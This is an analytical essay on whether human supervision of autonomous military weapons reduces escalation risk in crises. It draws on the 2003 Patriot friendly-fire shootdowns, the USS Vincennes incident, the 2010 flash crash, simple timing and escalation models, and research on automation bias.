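# Escalation Risk in Crises When Humans Supervise Military AI and When They Are Out of the Loop

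## Crises, escalation and the place of the human

Armed forces use a growing number of machines that can detect, classify and fire at a target without waiting for human approval. Sometimes a human supervisor watches the machine and can stop it, but in other cases nobody can intervene in time. Strategists disagree about how much the supervisor affects escalation risk, which is the chance that a confrontation between states turns into fighting or that limited fighting grows into a larger war. The debate draws on Cold War theory about how conflicts escalate and on a newer literature about human control of weapons, which developed separately.

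### Crises and escalation

A crisis is a confrontation in which governments believe that important interests are at stake, that they have little time to decide and that war has become more likely. It need not involve shooting. Ships may shadow one another, or aircraft may fly close to a border, while each side tries to work out what the other will do next.

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing a significant threshold. Because thresholds exist in people's minds, the amount of violence does not determine whether an act is escalatory. According to RAND, the atomic bombing of Hiroshima caused no more destruction than the firebombing of Tokyo five months earlier, yet American and Japanese leaders saw it as the start of a new phase of the war. American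 submarines, by contrast, wrecked Japan's economy by sinking its merchant ships, but no single step in that campaign changed the terms of the conflict.

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, reproduces a 1962 version with sixteen rungs, from "subcrisis disagreement" to all-out war and its aftermath. Conflicts also spread into new places or new kinds of warfare, which strategists call horizontal escalation. Once a crisis has begun, it tends to reinforce itself. One reason, according to *Back to the Brink* from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), is that not losing becomes a goal in its own right, whatever the original stakes.

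The escalation ladder best suits deliberate escalation, in which a government knows that an act will cross a line and orders it anyway because it expects to gain. In the First World War, for example, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare hoping to strangle the British economy. Britain fought on, and the United States entered the war much sooner than German leaders had expected.

Inadvertent escalation happens when someone orders an act without expecting the other side to see it as escalatory. In late 1950, United Nations forces pushed into North Korea. American officials considered whether China might intervene and dismissed the idea. Chinese leaders had tried to signal that they would, but their signals were too subtle, and they did not realise that Washington had missed them. China sent in its army, and the war went on for two more years. For decades, historians assumed that the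 approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, had provoked Beijing. Later work in Chinese records, which RAND cites, suggests that the real threshold was the 38th parallel, far to the south.

Escalation is accidental when nobody in authority intended the act that caused it. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force retaliated by bombing Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. RAND also counts escalation as accidental when troops act on purpose but against their leaders' wishes, because they misunderstood or ignored their orders.

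Each type of escalation calls for a different remedy. Threats can deter a government from escalating on purpose, but not one that does not know it is about to cross a line. That government needs to learn where the line is. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, training and clear rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fire. The remedies can also conflict, since measures that deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely.

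An autonomous weapon could produce either kind of unintended escalation. If it mistakes an airliner for a bomber, the escalation is accidental. If it hits the kind of target its commander intended, but the commander did not realise the other government would treat the strike as an act of war, the escalation is inadvertent and nothing has malfunctioned. Just as a soldier can misunderstand orders, a weapon can follow its rules in a situation that the people who wrote them never imagined.

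Miscalculation is a decision based on a wrong estimate of the facts, the other side's intentions or its likely response. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes took Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing everyone aboard. The US government called it an accident, but according to The Forge, Iranian leaders treated it as a deliberate act of aggression. If the American account is right, the crew misidentified the aircraft and Iranian leaders then mistook that error for aggression. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, sees the same danger with autonomous weapons. An error by one side's weapon may mislead the other side's commanders, and the two sides' weapons may also interact in ways neither side foresaw.

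How much a miscalculation matters depends partly on crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. When a crisis is stable, a government that has misread its opponent can still safely wait. Stability breaks down when leaders come to think that waiting will leave them unable to fight back. The political scientist Barry Posen described one way this could happen in the 1980s, and RAND treats his work as the leading study of inadvertent escalation. In a conventional war in Europe, NATO attacks on Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines might have made Moscow fear that it would soon be helpless against a nuclear first strike, and so tempted it to use its own nuclear weapons early, even if NATO had not meant to create that fear.

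### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control describe a person's place in relation to a "loop", roughly a fighter's cycle of observing, deciding and acting. *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It distinguished robots that can select and attack targets only on a human command, those that can do so under a human who can override them, and those that can do so with no human input. Leys and *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, both credit this typology to Human Rights Watch, although the 2012 report described it as already in common use.

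*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes machines that stop and wait for human approval, machines that continue unless a human halts them, and machines that continue with no human able to halt them. If the human does nothing, the first kind waits and the other two continue.

- **Human in the loop:** the machine proposes and a human must approve each use of force. If the human does nothing, the weapon does not fire.
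- **Human on the loop:** the machine acts by itself while a human supervises and can stop it. If the human does nothing, it fires.
- **Human out of the loop:** once somebody has activated it, the machine acts and no human can stop it in time. It fires whatever the human does.

When a human moves from in the loop to on the loop, the system stops waiting for approval and acts unless the human vetoes it. Moving the human out of the loop removes that veto. Scharre's paper mostly compares weapons that need approval with weapons that do not, so only parts of it are relevant to the effect of removing the veto.

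Writers define these terms differently. Scharre calls a weapon with a human in the loop "semi-autonomous", while the reference entry *Warfare* (2026) uses that word for a weapon with a human on the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, takes "out of the loop" to mean that humans are absent from the process, which is stricter than being unable to stop it in time. Human Rights Watch used a broader definition, counting a weapon as effectively out of the loop if its supervision was very weak.

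Ship defences show where the disagreement comes from. The Phalanx is a gun system that US Navy ships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. *Warfare* lists it with the out-of-the-loop systems because no human can keep up with it. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, classify comparable systems, such as the Dutch Goalkeeper, as on-the-loop because operators watch them and can shut them down. They found at least 30 countries that use or are developing supervised defences of this general kind. They also concede that an operator may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement and able only to prevent further ones, which would put the operator out of the loop for the first shot and on the loop for later ones.

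### A warship in a standoff

Suppose two navies face each other in a disputed strait. A destroyer's radar picks up an unidentified aircraft four minutes away and heading for the ship. It may be about to attack, or it may be a patrol plane testing the crew's nerve or an airliner with a broken transponder.

With a human in the loop, a ship's combat system can classify an aircraft as hostile and recommend firing a missile, but an officer must approve the launch. The officer can call the aircraft by radio, consult the captain or wait to see whether it turns. If the officer freezes or is busy with another contact, the ship does not fire, which spares the aircraft if it is an airliner but could be fatal to the crew if it is attacking.

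If the same officer is on the loop, the system signals that it will fire when the aircraft comes within a set distance. The officer can still use the radio and ask the captain, but the countdown now ends in a launch unless the officer stops it. Distraction therefore lets an unwanted missile go, whereas under the first setting it leaves the ship undefended.

In another version of this scenario, the officer is out of the loop. That morning, after a report of an imminent attack, the captain switched the system to a mode that engages any aircraft inside a set distance without the right identification signal. The system launches within a second or two of the aircraft coming inside that distance and gives no earlier notice. The officer may have had doubts about the contact for three minutes but cannot act on them.

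When a warship shoots down an aircraft, the government that lost the aircraft cannot easily tell whether an officer chose to fire, failed to prevent the shot or never had the chance to prevent it. The government that owns the ship can find out, and what it can truthfully say next depends on what it learns. Saying that an officer made a mistake sends a different message from saying that the system applied an order from that morning, and the other government may not believe either explanation.

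The same equipment can run in more than one of these settings. Leys notes that crews can set the Phalanx to engage incoming missiles automatically when waiting for approval could mean losing the ship. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the opposite example of the Altius drone, which the American company Anduril markets as having an operator "on the loop". The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the operator still makes the final call on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Armed forces therefore choose the human's role, within what the technology allows, and they could change it in the middle of a crisis.

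### Which decision, and when

Scharre and Horowitz argue that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task. A self-driving car, for example, steers itself while its passenger picks the destination. The task also affects how dangerous autonomy is. Once set, a land mine and a toaster both work with humans out of the loop, but the mine is far more dangerous.

Military decisions come in levels too. The lowest level is the single engagement, such as whether to fire at a particular aircraft. Commanders above it decide where to send ships and what orders to give them. Political leaders decide whether to go to war, hold back or negotiate. Leys expects leaders to keep these strategic decisions even as machines take part in lower-level ones. The destroyer's crew can thus be out of the loop for the shot while the president remains fully in charge of whether it leads to war, so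 anyone who describes humans as "out of the loop" has to specify which decision they mean.

Keeping leaders in control of large decisions does not rule out escalation. Leaders kept that control after stray bombs fell on London in 1940, but the bombing of cities still spread because the accident had changed what each side wanted to do. At Lexington in April 1775, a shot that neither commander had ordered set off a general exchange of fire before anyone higher up could consider the matter. Leaders also rely on commanders for information and options, and Leys expects machines to affect commanders' work most directly.

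A human who is out of the loop has still made choices, but made them earlier. Scharre points out that an autonomous weapon selects targets by criteria that people wrote, and CNAS (2016) describes such weapons as programmed and launched by humans, then free to pick targets over a wide area within preset limits. Israel's Harpy, for example, flies a search pattern, looks for enemy radars and dives into one that fits its parameters. The person who launches it has chosen the area, the time and the type of target, but does not know which radar it will hit.

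Choices of this kind become outdated as circumstances change. In a hypothetical case published by Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval covers attacking them individually. In a crisis, the political situation can change just as quickly. If the two governments in the strait agree at noon to pull back, but word has not reached the ship, the captain's morning order still governs what happens to an aircraft at 12:05.

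### Weapons and decision-support systems

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) observed that this definition covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of the loop. A source that discusses "autonomous weapons" in general may therefore not be comparing the two.

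A decision-support system only informs or advises a human, who then decides. Leys describes plans for air warfare that would use both decision-support software, which recommends to commanders how to deploy their aircraft, and robotic wingmen, which fly alongside human pilots. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) separates its research on autonomous weapons from its work on the automated digital tools that Israel's military has used in Gaza.

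A faulty autonomous weapon fires at something it should not, while a faulty decision-support system gives a false belief to a person with authority, who may command much more than one missile. A general who approves every strike is in the loop by definition, even if everything he knows about the enemy comes from software. The same program can also serve in either role. On a destroyer, a program that labels aircraft hostile is decision support as long as an officer must approve the launch. If the captain switches to automatic, that program becomes part of an autonomous weapon, with the same flaws.

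Newer products make the distinction even less clear. Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps, and Just Security finds it unclear where such agents would fall under the Pentagon's definitions. It adds that in the war in Iran, AI has already automated or advised on steps before and after anyone fires a weapon.

In a crisis where a machine may fire, the difference between having a supervisor who can stop it and having none raises three questions. How does escalation proceed from the first shot, and how fast? How can either side stop the escalation? What consequences do leaders expect to face for an error, given that they may have to answer for a shot that no human chose?

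## How speed limits a supervisor's power to stop escalation

A supervisor can stop a machine only during the intervention window, which runs from when the supervisor first learns what the machine is about to do to the last moment anyone can stop it. A supervisor who needs longer than that to act is effectively out of the loop, even if formally on it. Some strategists fear that fast weapons will eliminate this window, and that opposing machines could then fight each other before a human on either side steps in.

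### How long a supervisor has

Suppose a ship's radar detects what appears to be a missile 25 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres a second. It would arrive in about 83 seconds. The ship's defence system alerts the supervisor 10 seconds after detection and fires at 50 seconds, when the object is 10 kilometres away. The supervisor therefore has 40 seconds to decide that it is not a missile and press the stop button. If the system fires as soon as it detects the object, the supervisor has no time to intervene, even with the same console and stop button.

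At 1,000 metres a second, the missile arrives in 25 seconds, so a system that waited 50 seconds would never fire. If the system again fires when the missile is 10 kilometres away, it does so at 15 seconds, and an alert at 10 seconds leaves the supervisor five seconds to stop it. The supervisor would really have less time than that, because the ship's own missile needs time to fly out and the system therefore has to fire earlier against a faster target.

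The same sum works for other cases. If the radar detects the target at distance D, the system fires when the target is at distance d, the target flies at speed v and the alert comes a seconds after detection, then:

window = (D − d) / v − a

With the distances above, a supervisor who needs 20 seconds to read the display and act can prevent the first shot only if the target flies at 500 metres a second or less. A longer-range radar, a quicker alert or a later shot would give the supervisor more time. However, firing later may leave the ship no chance of a second shot if the first misses, and a quicker alert is based on less information about the target.

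The time a supervisor needs can also grow. Scharre lists delays in communication, the time it takes to realise that something is wrong and the time it takes to work out what to do. His example of slow understanding is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The first failures and the automatic responses to them took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find a closed valve that should have been open, and two hours and 20 minutes to find a second valve that had stuck open.

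Poor displays also use up time. The crew of the USS Vincennes had about four minutes between the Iranian airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces part of their confusion to the ship's Aegis combat system, which did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads. An engineer with combat experience had pressed for such an indicator in the 1970s, but his managers turned him down. Humans were in the loop on the Vincennes, but a supervisor on the loop would have had to make the same comparison in less time. *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026) argues more generally that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military has fielded a system.

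A supervisor can lose all chance to intervene if the radio link breaks. Scharre distinguishes weapons that stop attacking new targets when they lose contact from "fail-deadly" weapons, which carry on. An enemy who jams the link to a fail-deadly weapon moves the human from on the loop to out of the loop. Crews next to the weapon are less vulnerable to this loss of control because they can physically disable it.

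A supervisor who is too slow to stop the first shot can still prevent later ones, although in a crisis the first may matter most. For example, a faulty launcher might hold 16 missiles and fire one every 10 seconds at friendly or civilian aircraft. If a supervisor needed 35 seconds after the first launch to understand the fault and stop it, the launcher would fire four missiles. If nobody could intervene, it would fire all 16. With ten launchers that ran the same software and shared the same fault, the totals would be 40 and 160. Scharre thinks such repeated failures are the main danger of autonomous weapons, because thousands of identical machines may make exactly the same mistake at once, which thousands of people are unlikely to do.

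### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, can run in a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, notes that operators can abort a missile in flight, so they can still intervene for a short time after launch.

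When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a nuclear missile defense system, and Hawley's early studies suggested that its rules worked poorly for ambiguous contacts in crowded skies. The Army changed its position in the 1991 Gulf War, and crews switched to automatic mode because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for people to handle each step of an engagement. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Controlling armed robots*, the belief that this was safe lasted into the 2003 Iraq War, even though Patriot had misclassified what it was tracking in tests.

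The first shootdown happened on 23 March 2003, local time, as a British Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly at them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" challenge, got no reply and fired. Their missile killed the pilot and the navigator.

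Scharre says this battery was in the mode that requires human approval, and the British account fits that, since the crew had about a minute to decide and launched the missile themselves. A human was therefore in the loop, though the wording of some accounts could suggest otherwise. The Ministry of Defence calls the battery "autonomous", meaning that it had no direct link to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. FlightGlobal writes of an "autonomous mode", which readers could easily mistake for automatic fire.

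Several things had gone wrong by then. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world. Narrower criteria based on Iraq's weapons might have excluded the Tornado. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

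The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board of inquiry believed that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An operator's hesitation would probably have saved the aircraft in semi-automatic mode, but could have let the missile launch in automatic mode.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, which Hawley says was a false track created by electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, and either did not know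 or did not remember that the battery was in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. When the interceptor switched on its seeker to look for the missile, it detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

US Central Command officially gave a different account. It found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 *Washington Post* story in the AI Incident Database. Hawley says the operators were reacting to a target that did not exist, and that the jet happened to be nearby. In both accounts, the operators believed they faced a missile.

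Because the battery was in automatic mode, its operators were nominally on the loop. They had unlimited time to intervene while the launchers were on standby, but lost it when an officer ordered the launchers made ready, without realising that the order would have this effect. After that, they could only abort the missile in flight. An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

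#### What changed afterwards

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its approval for each shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that procedure to work. The batteries launched nothing more in that phase of the war, and luckily no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017. An Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also recommended operating the system manually.

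The Army later added checks to the chain of people who decide on a launch and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. It did not make training much longer, and Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software. The Royal Air Force adopted an identification check after take-off and set out to modify the Tornado to warn its crew whenever the equipment failed.

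Patriot's automation had also worked against missiles, so slowing the system down risked weakening that defense. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The board concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than this war, and called for more operator control.

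Scharre argues that human involvement prevented many more accidents after the first two. He suggests that a Patriot nobody could halt might have kept mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the shootdowns were eleven days apart and commanders changed the launcher settings between them. They could also change the settings of an unsupervised weapon once it had finished its mission. The Patriot record is therefore better evidence of how an army corrects a mistake over several days than of how a supervisor stops one within seconds. It also includes no battery that ran with humans formally out of the loop.

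Neither shootdown led to escalation, because the victims were on the same side as the crews who fired. British and American investigators shared evidence, and Britain accepted that the loss was an accident. Rivals in a crisis would have less reason to trust each other's accounts.

### When machines respond to machines

If a weapon can fire before its own supervisor intervenes, two opposing weapons might exchange several shots before anyone on either side does. The argument that this could start or widen a war has four premises:

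1. Machines respond faster than people can.
2. The machines on each side respond to what the other side's machines do.
3. Each response is at least as strong as the one before it.
4. Nobody can undo the effects in time to prevent a wider war.

Direct evidence is scarce. RAND researchers saw machine speed lead to inadvertent escalation in a wargame, but most writers rely on an analogy with the stock market. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 10 per cent in minutes. US regulators traced the start to one automated program, which sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the falling prices in ways that drove prices down further. Leys describes the general fear as trading algorithms locked in a tit-for-tat sell-off that humans notice only when it is over.

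The cause of the crash is still disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said his conduct was significantly responsible for the conditions that led to the crash. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse. The evidence supports that claim, but not the stronger one that machines caused the crash by reacting to each other.

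#### Are machines faster in the ways that matter?

Computers can classify a target and order a shot faster than a person can, and short-range ship defences depend on that speed. In physical combat, however, each response also includes the time a weapon takes to reach its target. A drone flying at 250 metres a second takes almost seven minutes to travel 100 kilometres, however fast its software is. When opposing forces are that far apart, people have time to act between strikes. They have less time when ships or aircraft operate close together, as they often do in a crisis, and may have none in electronic warfare or cyber operations, where no weapon has to travel.

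Trading programs can place many orders in the time a missile takes to leave its launcher, so the stock market is a poor guide to how quickly a naval clash would develop. Scharre himself doubts that human approval would always slow weapons much. He suggests that for many uses, a person could authorise the target and leave the rest to the machine with little delay.

#### Do they respond to each other?

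A defence that only shoots down incoming missiles does not produce a chain of attacks unless the other side's machines respond to the interception by firing again. Such a chain requires weapons whose targets include whatever attacks them or appears about to attack.

An incident between the two Patriot shootdowns resembled one step in such a chain. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that destroyed the radar but killed nobody. A machine's action had provoked an attack from its own side, although a person decided to fire. If a drone with an automatic self-defence rule had been in the pilot's place, both the lock-on and the attack could have happened without a human decision.

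Designers cannot easily test for this in advance. Rivals keep their software secret, as trading firms do, so neither side can run its machines against the other's. Leys adds that experience may not help much, because lessons from an encounter between two older systems may not apply to their replacements. He uses AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that defeated the world's best human Go player in 2017, to show how strange machine strategies can become. It played against itself and developed moves that Go experts found alien. A weapon with a short list of permitted targets has far fewer options than a Go program, so the comparison is limited, but it suggests why a commander who understands each of two machines separately may still fail to predict how they will interact.

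#### Does each response match or exceed the last?

Speed alone does not make a response larger. Armed forces can restrict a machine to destroying whatever is attacking it, and Scharre describes a setting in which a vehicle that has lost contact may use only limited, proportional force to defend itself. Two machines under that rule might destroy each other, and the fight might end there. Machines can also run out of ammunition, which limits how long they can keep firing.

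Responses grow larger than the attacks that prompted them if commanders want to suppress nearby systems as well as the source of an attack, or if one machine's report of an attack triggers responses from other machines nearby. A missile fired at a single drone could then draw fire on the launcher, its radar and the other launchers linked to it. The premise that responses grow is the least certain of the four, because it depends on rules that governments seldom publish.

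#### Can anyone undo the damage?

The flash crash was largely reversible. Share prices recovered much of their losses the same afternoon, and exchanges cancelled some of the most extreme trades. The sinking of a ship cannot be undone in this way. Stock exchanges have also used automatic cut-offs to halt trading when prices fall too fast, but two governments in a standoff have no outside authority that can impose a halt, so they would have to arrange one themselves.

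Even when governments cannot repair the damage, they can still limit what follows by apologising, paying compensation or deciding not to retaliate. These choices may take days. The fourth premise is therefore strong for the lives and equipment lost in the exchange, but weaker for the war that might follow. It holds for the war as well only if the exchange goes so far that leaders think they have no acceptable way to stop.

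### A simple model of the exchange

A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Let the first response have a strength of 1, measured for instance in missiles fired. Each later response is g times as strong as the one before it, and a new one comes every c seconds. Humans need h seconds to halt the exchange. By then, the strength of the latest response is:

g^(h/c)

If g is 1.5, c is 30 seconds and h is 120 seconds, there is time for four rounds of growth. The strength of the response rises from 1 to 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and then 5.1. The five responses add up to about 13 times the strength of the first.

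| Growth per response (g) | Seconds between responses (c) | Seconds needed to halt (h) | Strength when humans halt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 | 120 | 5.1 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 60 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| 1.5 | 120 | 120 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 120 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 120 | 0.06 |

With humans out of the loop, the exchange continues until it dies out or one side runs out of weapons. If each response is 1.5 times as large as the last (g = 1.5) and each round takes 30 seconds (c = 30), then after five minutes the latest response would be about 58 times the size of the first. A supervisor who could halt the exchange after two minutes would stop it at about five times. That is a large reduction, but the supervisor would still be too slow to prevent the first four rounds.

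Supervision makes less difference in two situations. If g is below 1, each response is weaker than the last, and the exchange dies out whether or not anyone can stop it. If responses come every 10 seconds and the exchange is growing, both sides may have emptied their launchers before a supervisor who needs two minutes can act. Supervision is most valuable when an exchange would grow, but slowly enough for people to stop it.

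Nobody has measured g for real weapons, and it would probably change during a fight. The model also assumes that only strength matters. An exchange that fades after two shots could still lead to war if the first shot killed a hundred sailors.

A supervisor with ample time to switch off their side's machines may still decide not to do so alone, a difficulty that the value of h hides. Switching them off should end the chain, because the other side's machines would have nothing new to respond to. But the supervisor has to accept the last blow without replying, and cannot rule out that another attack is already on its way.

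### Fear of a faster opponent

Speed may also matter before anyone fires. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Michael Horowitz argued that a government facing a faster opponent may fear losing before it can respond, and so have reason to strike first. According to Ding, Horowitz re-examined the Cuban Missile Crisis with autonomous naval ships added and emphasized the risk of accidents with systems that nobody could control. His argument concerns autonomous weapons generally, so it does not show what difference a supervisor's veto would make.

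Suppose, as an invented example, that a government values peace at 100 and a war in which it strikes first at 40. A war in which its opponent strikes first is worth 30 if the opponent is slow, but 0 if the opponent is fast enough to destroy most of the government's forces at once. Striking first guarantees a war, while waiting leads to one only if the opponent attacks. Against the slow opponent, the government does better by striking first only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 86 per cent. Against the fast one, that threshold falls to 60 per cent.

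Greater speed makes a first strike more tempting in this example, but a government would still have to think an enemy attack more likely than not before striking. Preemptive wars have been rare, according to Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen* (1995), which Ding cites. That record shows that fear of being attacked has seldom been enough by itself to start a war, but it predates today's autonomous weapons, which could change the pattern.

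Fast machines could also make waiting safer. If a ship's automatic defence can stop most of an opening attack, its government loses less by letting the other side move first. In the example, a good defence might raise the value of being attacked by the fast opponent from 0 back to 30, so the government would need to be more certain before striking first. Whether speed destabilises a crisis therefore depends on whether it helps the attacker or the defender more. The same system may help both, since drones that protect a fleet can often be used to attack another.

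Ding objects on different grounds, arguing that writers on AI accidents, including Horowitz, have concentrated on features such as autonomy and neglected how contractors develop and test military software. In his account, crews usually try a system too late for anyone to change its basic design. His argument concerns what makes accidents more likely and doesn't address the fear of a fast opponent. But it means that two weapons with the same speed and human role could carry quite different risks.

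Leys also describes a pressure to remove supervisors. If one side speeds up its weapons, the other may feel that its supervisors slow it down too much, so it removes them and speeds up too. Leys therefore calls autonomy "both a cause and effect" of faster warfare. A government might do this over years of weapons development, or in an afternoon by changing a setting. The Patriot restrictions of 2003 are evidence that commanders can also be pressed to slow their weapons down. After two fatal mistakes, American commanders accepted slower defences during the war, although by then they faced few incoming missiles and ran little risk of losing.

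Leys uses invented scenarios to illustrate what might happen in a crisis, and some of them suggest opposite conclusions. In one, an American drone escorting a piloted F-35 over the South China Sea rams a Chinese drone that has come too close. He expects both governments to respond more mildly than they would to a pilot's death, but also to send out more unmanned patrols. Crises could then become more frequent but individually less dangerous.

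In another scenario, war begins when an American drone classifies the radar of an automated Chinese air-defence system as hostile and attacks it. The fight destroys both machines and the records that might have explained what happened, and each government accuses the other of starting it. Leys acknowledges having little historical data on such weapons, and neither scenario compares a supervised weapon with an unsupervised one.

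In the second scenario, the machines stop fighting almost immediately because neither survives, and the governments then escalate at human speed. People often have this kind of scenario in mind when they speak of wars at machine speed, although it involves no runaway exchange. A supervisor able to intervene before the first shot might have prevented that war, but the power to halt only later shots would not have helped, because the machines had already stopped fighting.

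## Why a supervisor with enough time may still not stop the machine

A supervisor may have 40 seconds and a working stop button and still let a mistaken shot go ahead. Time helps only if the supervisor has some reason to doubt the machine and is prepared to act on it. Some people go along with a machine that is mistaken, while others overrule one that is right, and either error can make a crisis worse.

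### What a veto needs besides time

On the destroyer in the strait, the display labels an approaching aircraft hostile. If the supervisor sees only that label, extra time helps little. To decide whether to veto, the supervisor needs independent information, meaning evidence that would not be wrong for the same reason as the machine, such as a radio reply from the pilot or a report from another ship. A second screen using the same radar does not count, because a radar fault would cause the same error on both.

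The supervisor also has to understand which mode the system is in, what mistakes it tends to make and what its controls do. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to be made ready in April 2003 did not realise they would then fire automatically.

A lieutenant who must ask the captain before halting the ship's defences has no real authority to halt them. The captain has that authority, but needs the same information and understanding as the lieutenant and has less time left to decide.

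Even a supervisor with enough time must be willing to overrule the machine. If an approaching aircraft really is attacking a ship, switching off the ship's defence may lead to deaths on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite psychological research which finds that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action with the same results. They do not apply this finding to the difference between humans in the loop and on the loop, but it suggests that the difference matters. An officer in the loop has to approve the shot, so one who is in doubt will lean towards holding fire. The same doubt may end with a launch if the officer is on the loop, where the machine fires unless someone acts to stop it.

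A supervisor can easily fail to meet one of the four requirements. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, will meet all four only about 66 per cent of the time.

### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Automation bias occurs when a person follows a machine's output despite available evidence that should have led them to reject it. The person may act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Someone who accepts a wrong output with no means of checking it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

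Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a correct output that the person had reason to accept. Kahn and colleagues point out that curing over-reliance on a machine does not automatically cause or cure algorithm aversion, and vice versa. A crew might learn to question its computer's alarms and still ignore the computer when it correctly labels an aircraft as civilian.

Too much or too little trust in the machine can escalate a crisis. A crew that defers to a false "hostile" label may shoot down an airliner, and so may a crew that disbelieves a true "civilian" label. If a crew disbelieves a true warning of an attack, the ship is hit, sailors die, and their government comes under pressure to retaliate. Leaders who dismiss a correct report that the other side is pulling back may keep preparing for an attack that is no longer coming.

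An invented example shows why it matters whether a supervisor is present. Suppose a fleet's automatic defences decide to fire 100 times in a war, and five of those decisions are mistakes.

| Supervisor | Mistaken shots that go ahead | Needed shots stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can intervene | 5 | 0 |
| Usually defers to the machine | 4 | 1 |
| Judges well but not perfectly | 1 | 10 |
| Usually distrusts the machine | 0 | 50 |

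The deferential supervisor is barely better than none. The good supervisor prevents four mistaken shots but also stops ten needed ones, which is worthwhile only if a mistaken shot does more than two and a half times as much harm as stopping a needed one. That is easy to believe in a standoff between nuclear powers, where one mistaken shot might start a war, but less so during a heavy missile attack.

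A more reliable weapon makes fewer mistakes, but its supervisor may be less likely to catch the ones that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Chatbots may have a similar effect. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on them even when they knew the answer was wrong.

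### Petrov's false alarm

In 1983 a computerised Soviet early-warning system detected what looked like an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged the warning false and chose not to alert his superiors (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). Some people credit him with saving the world, although nobody can know what his superiors would have done with the warning.

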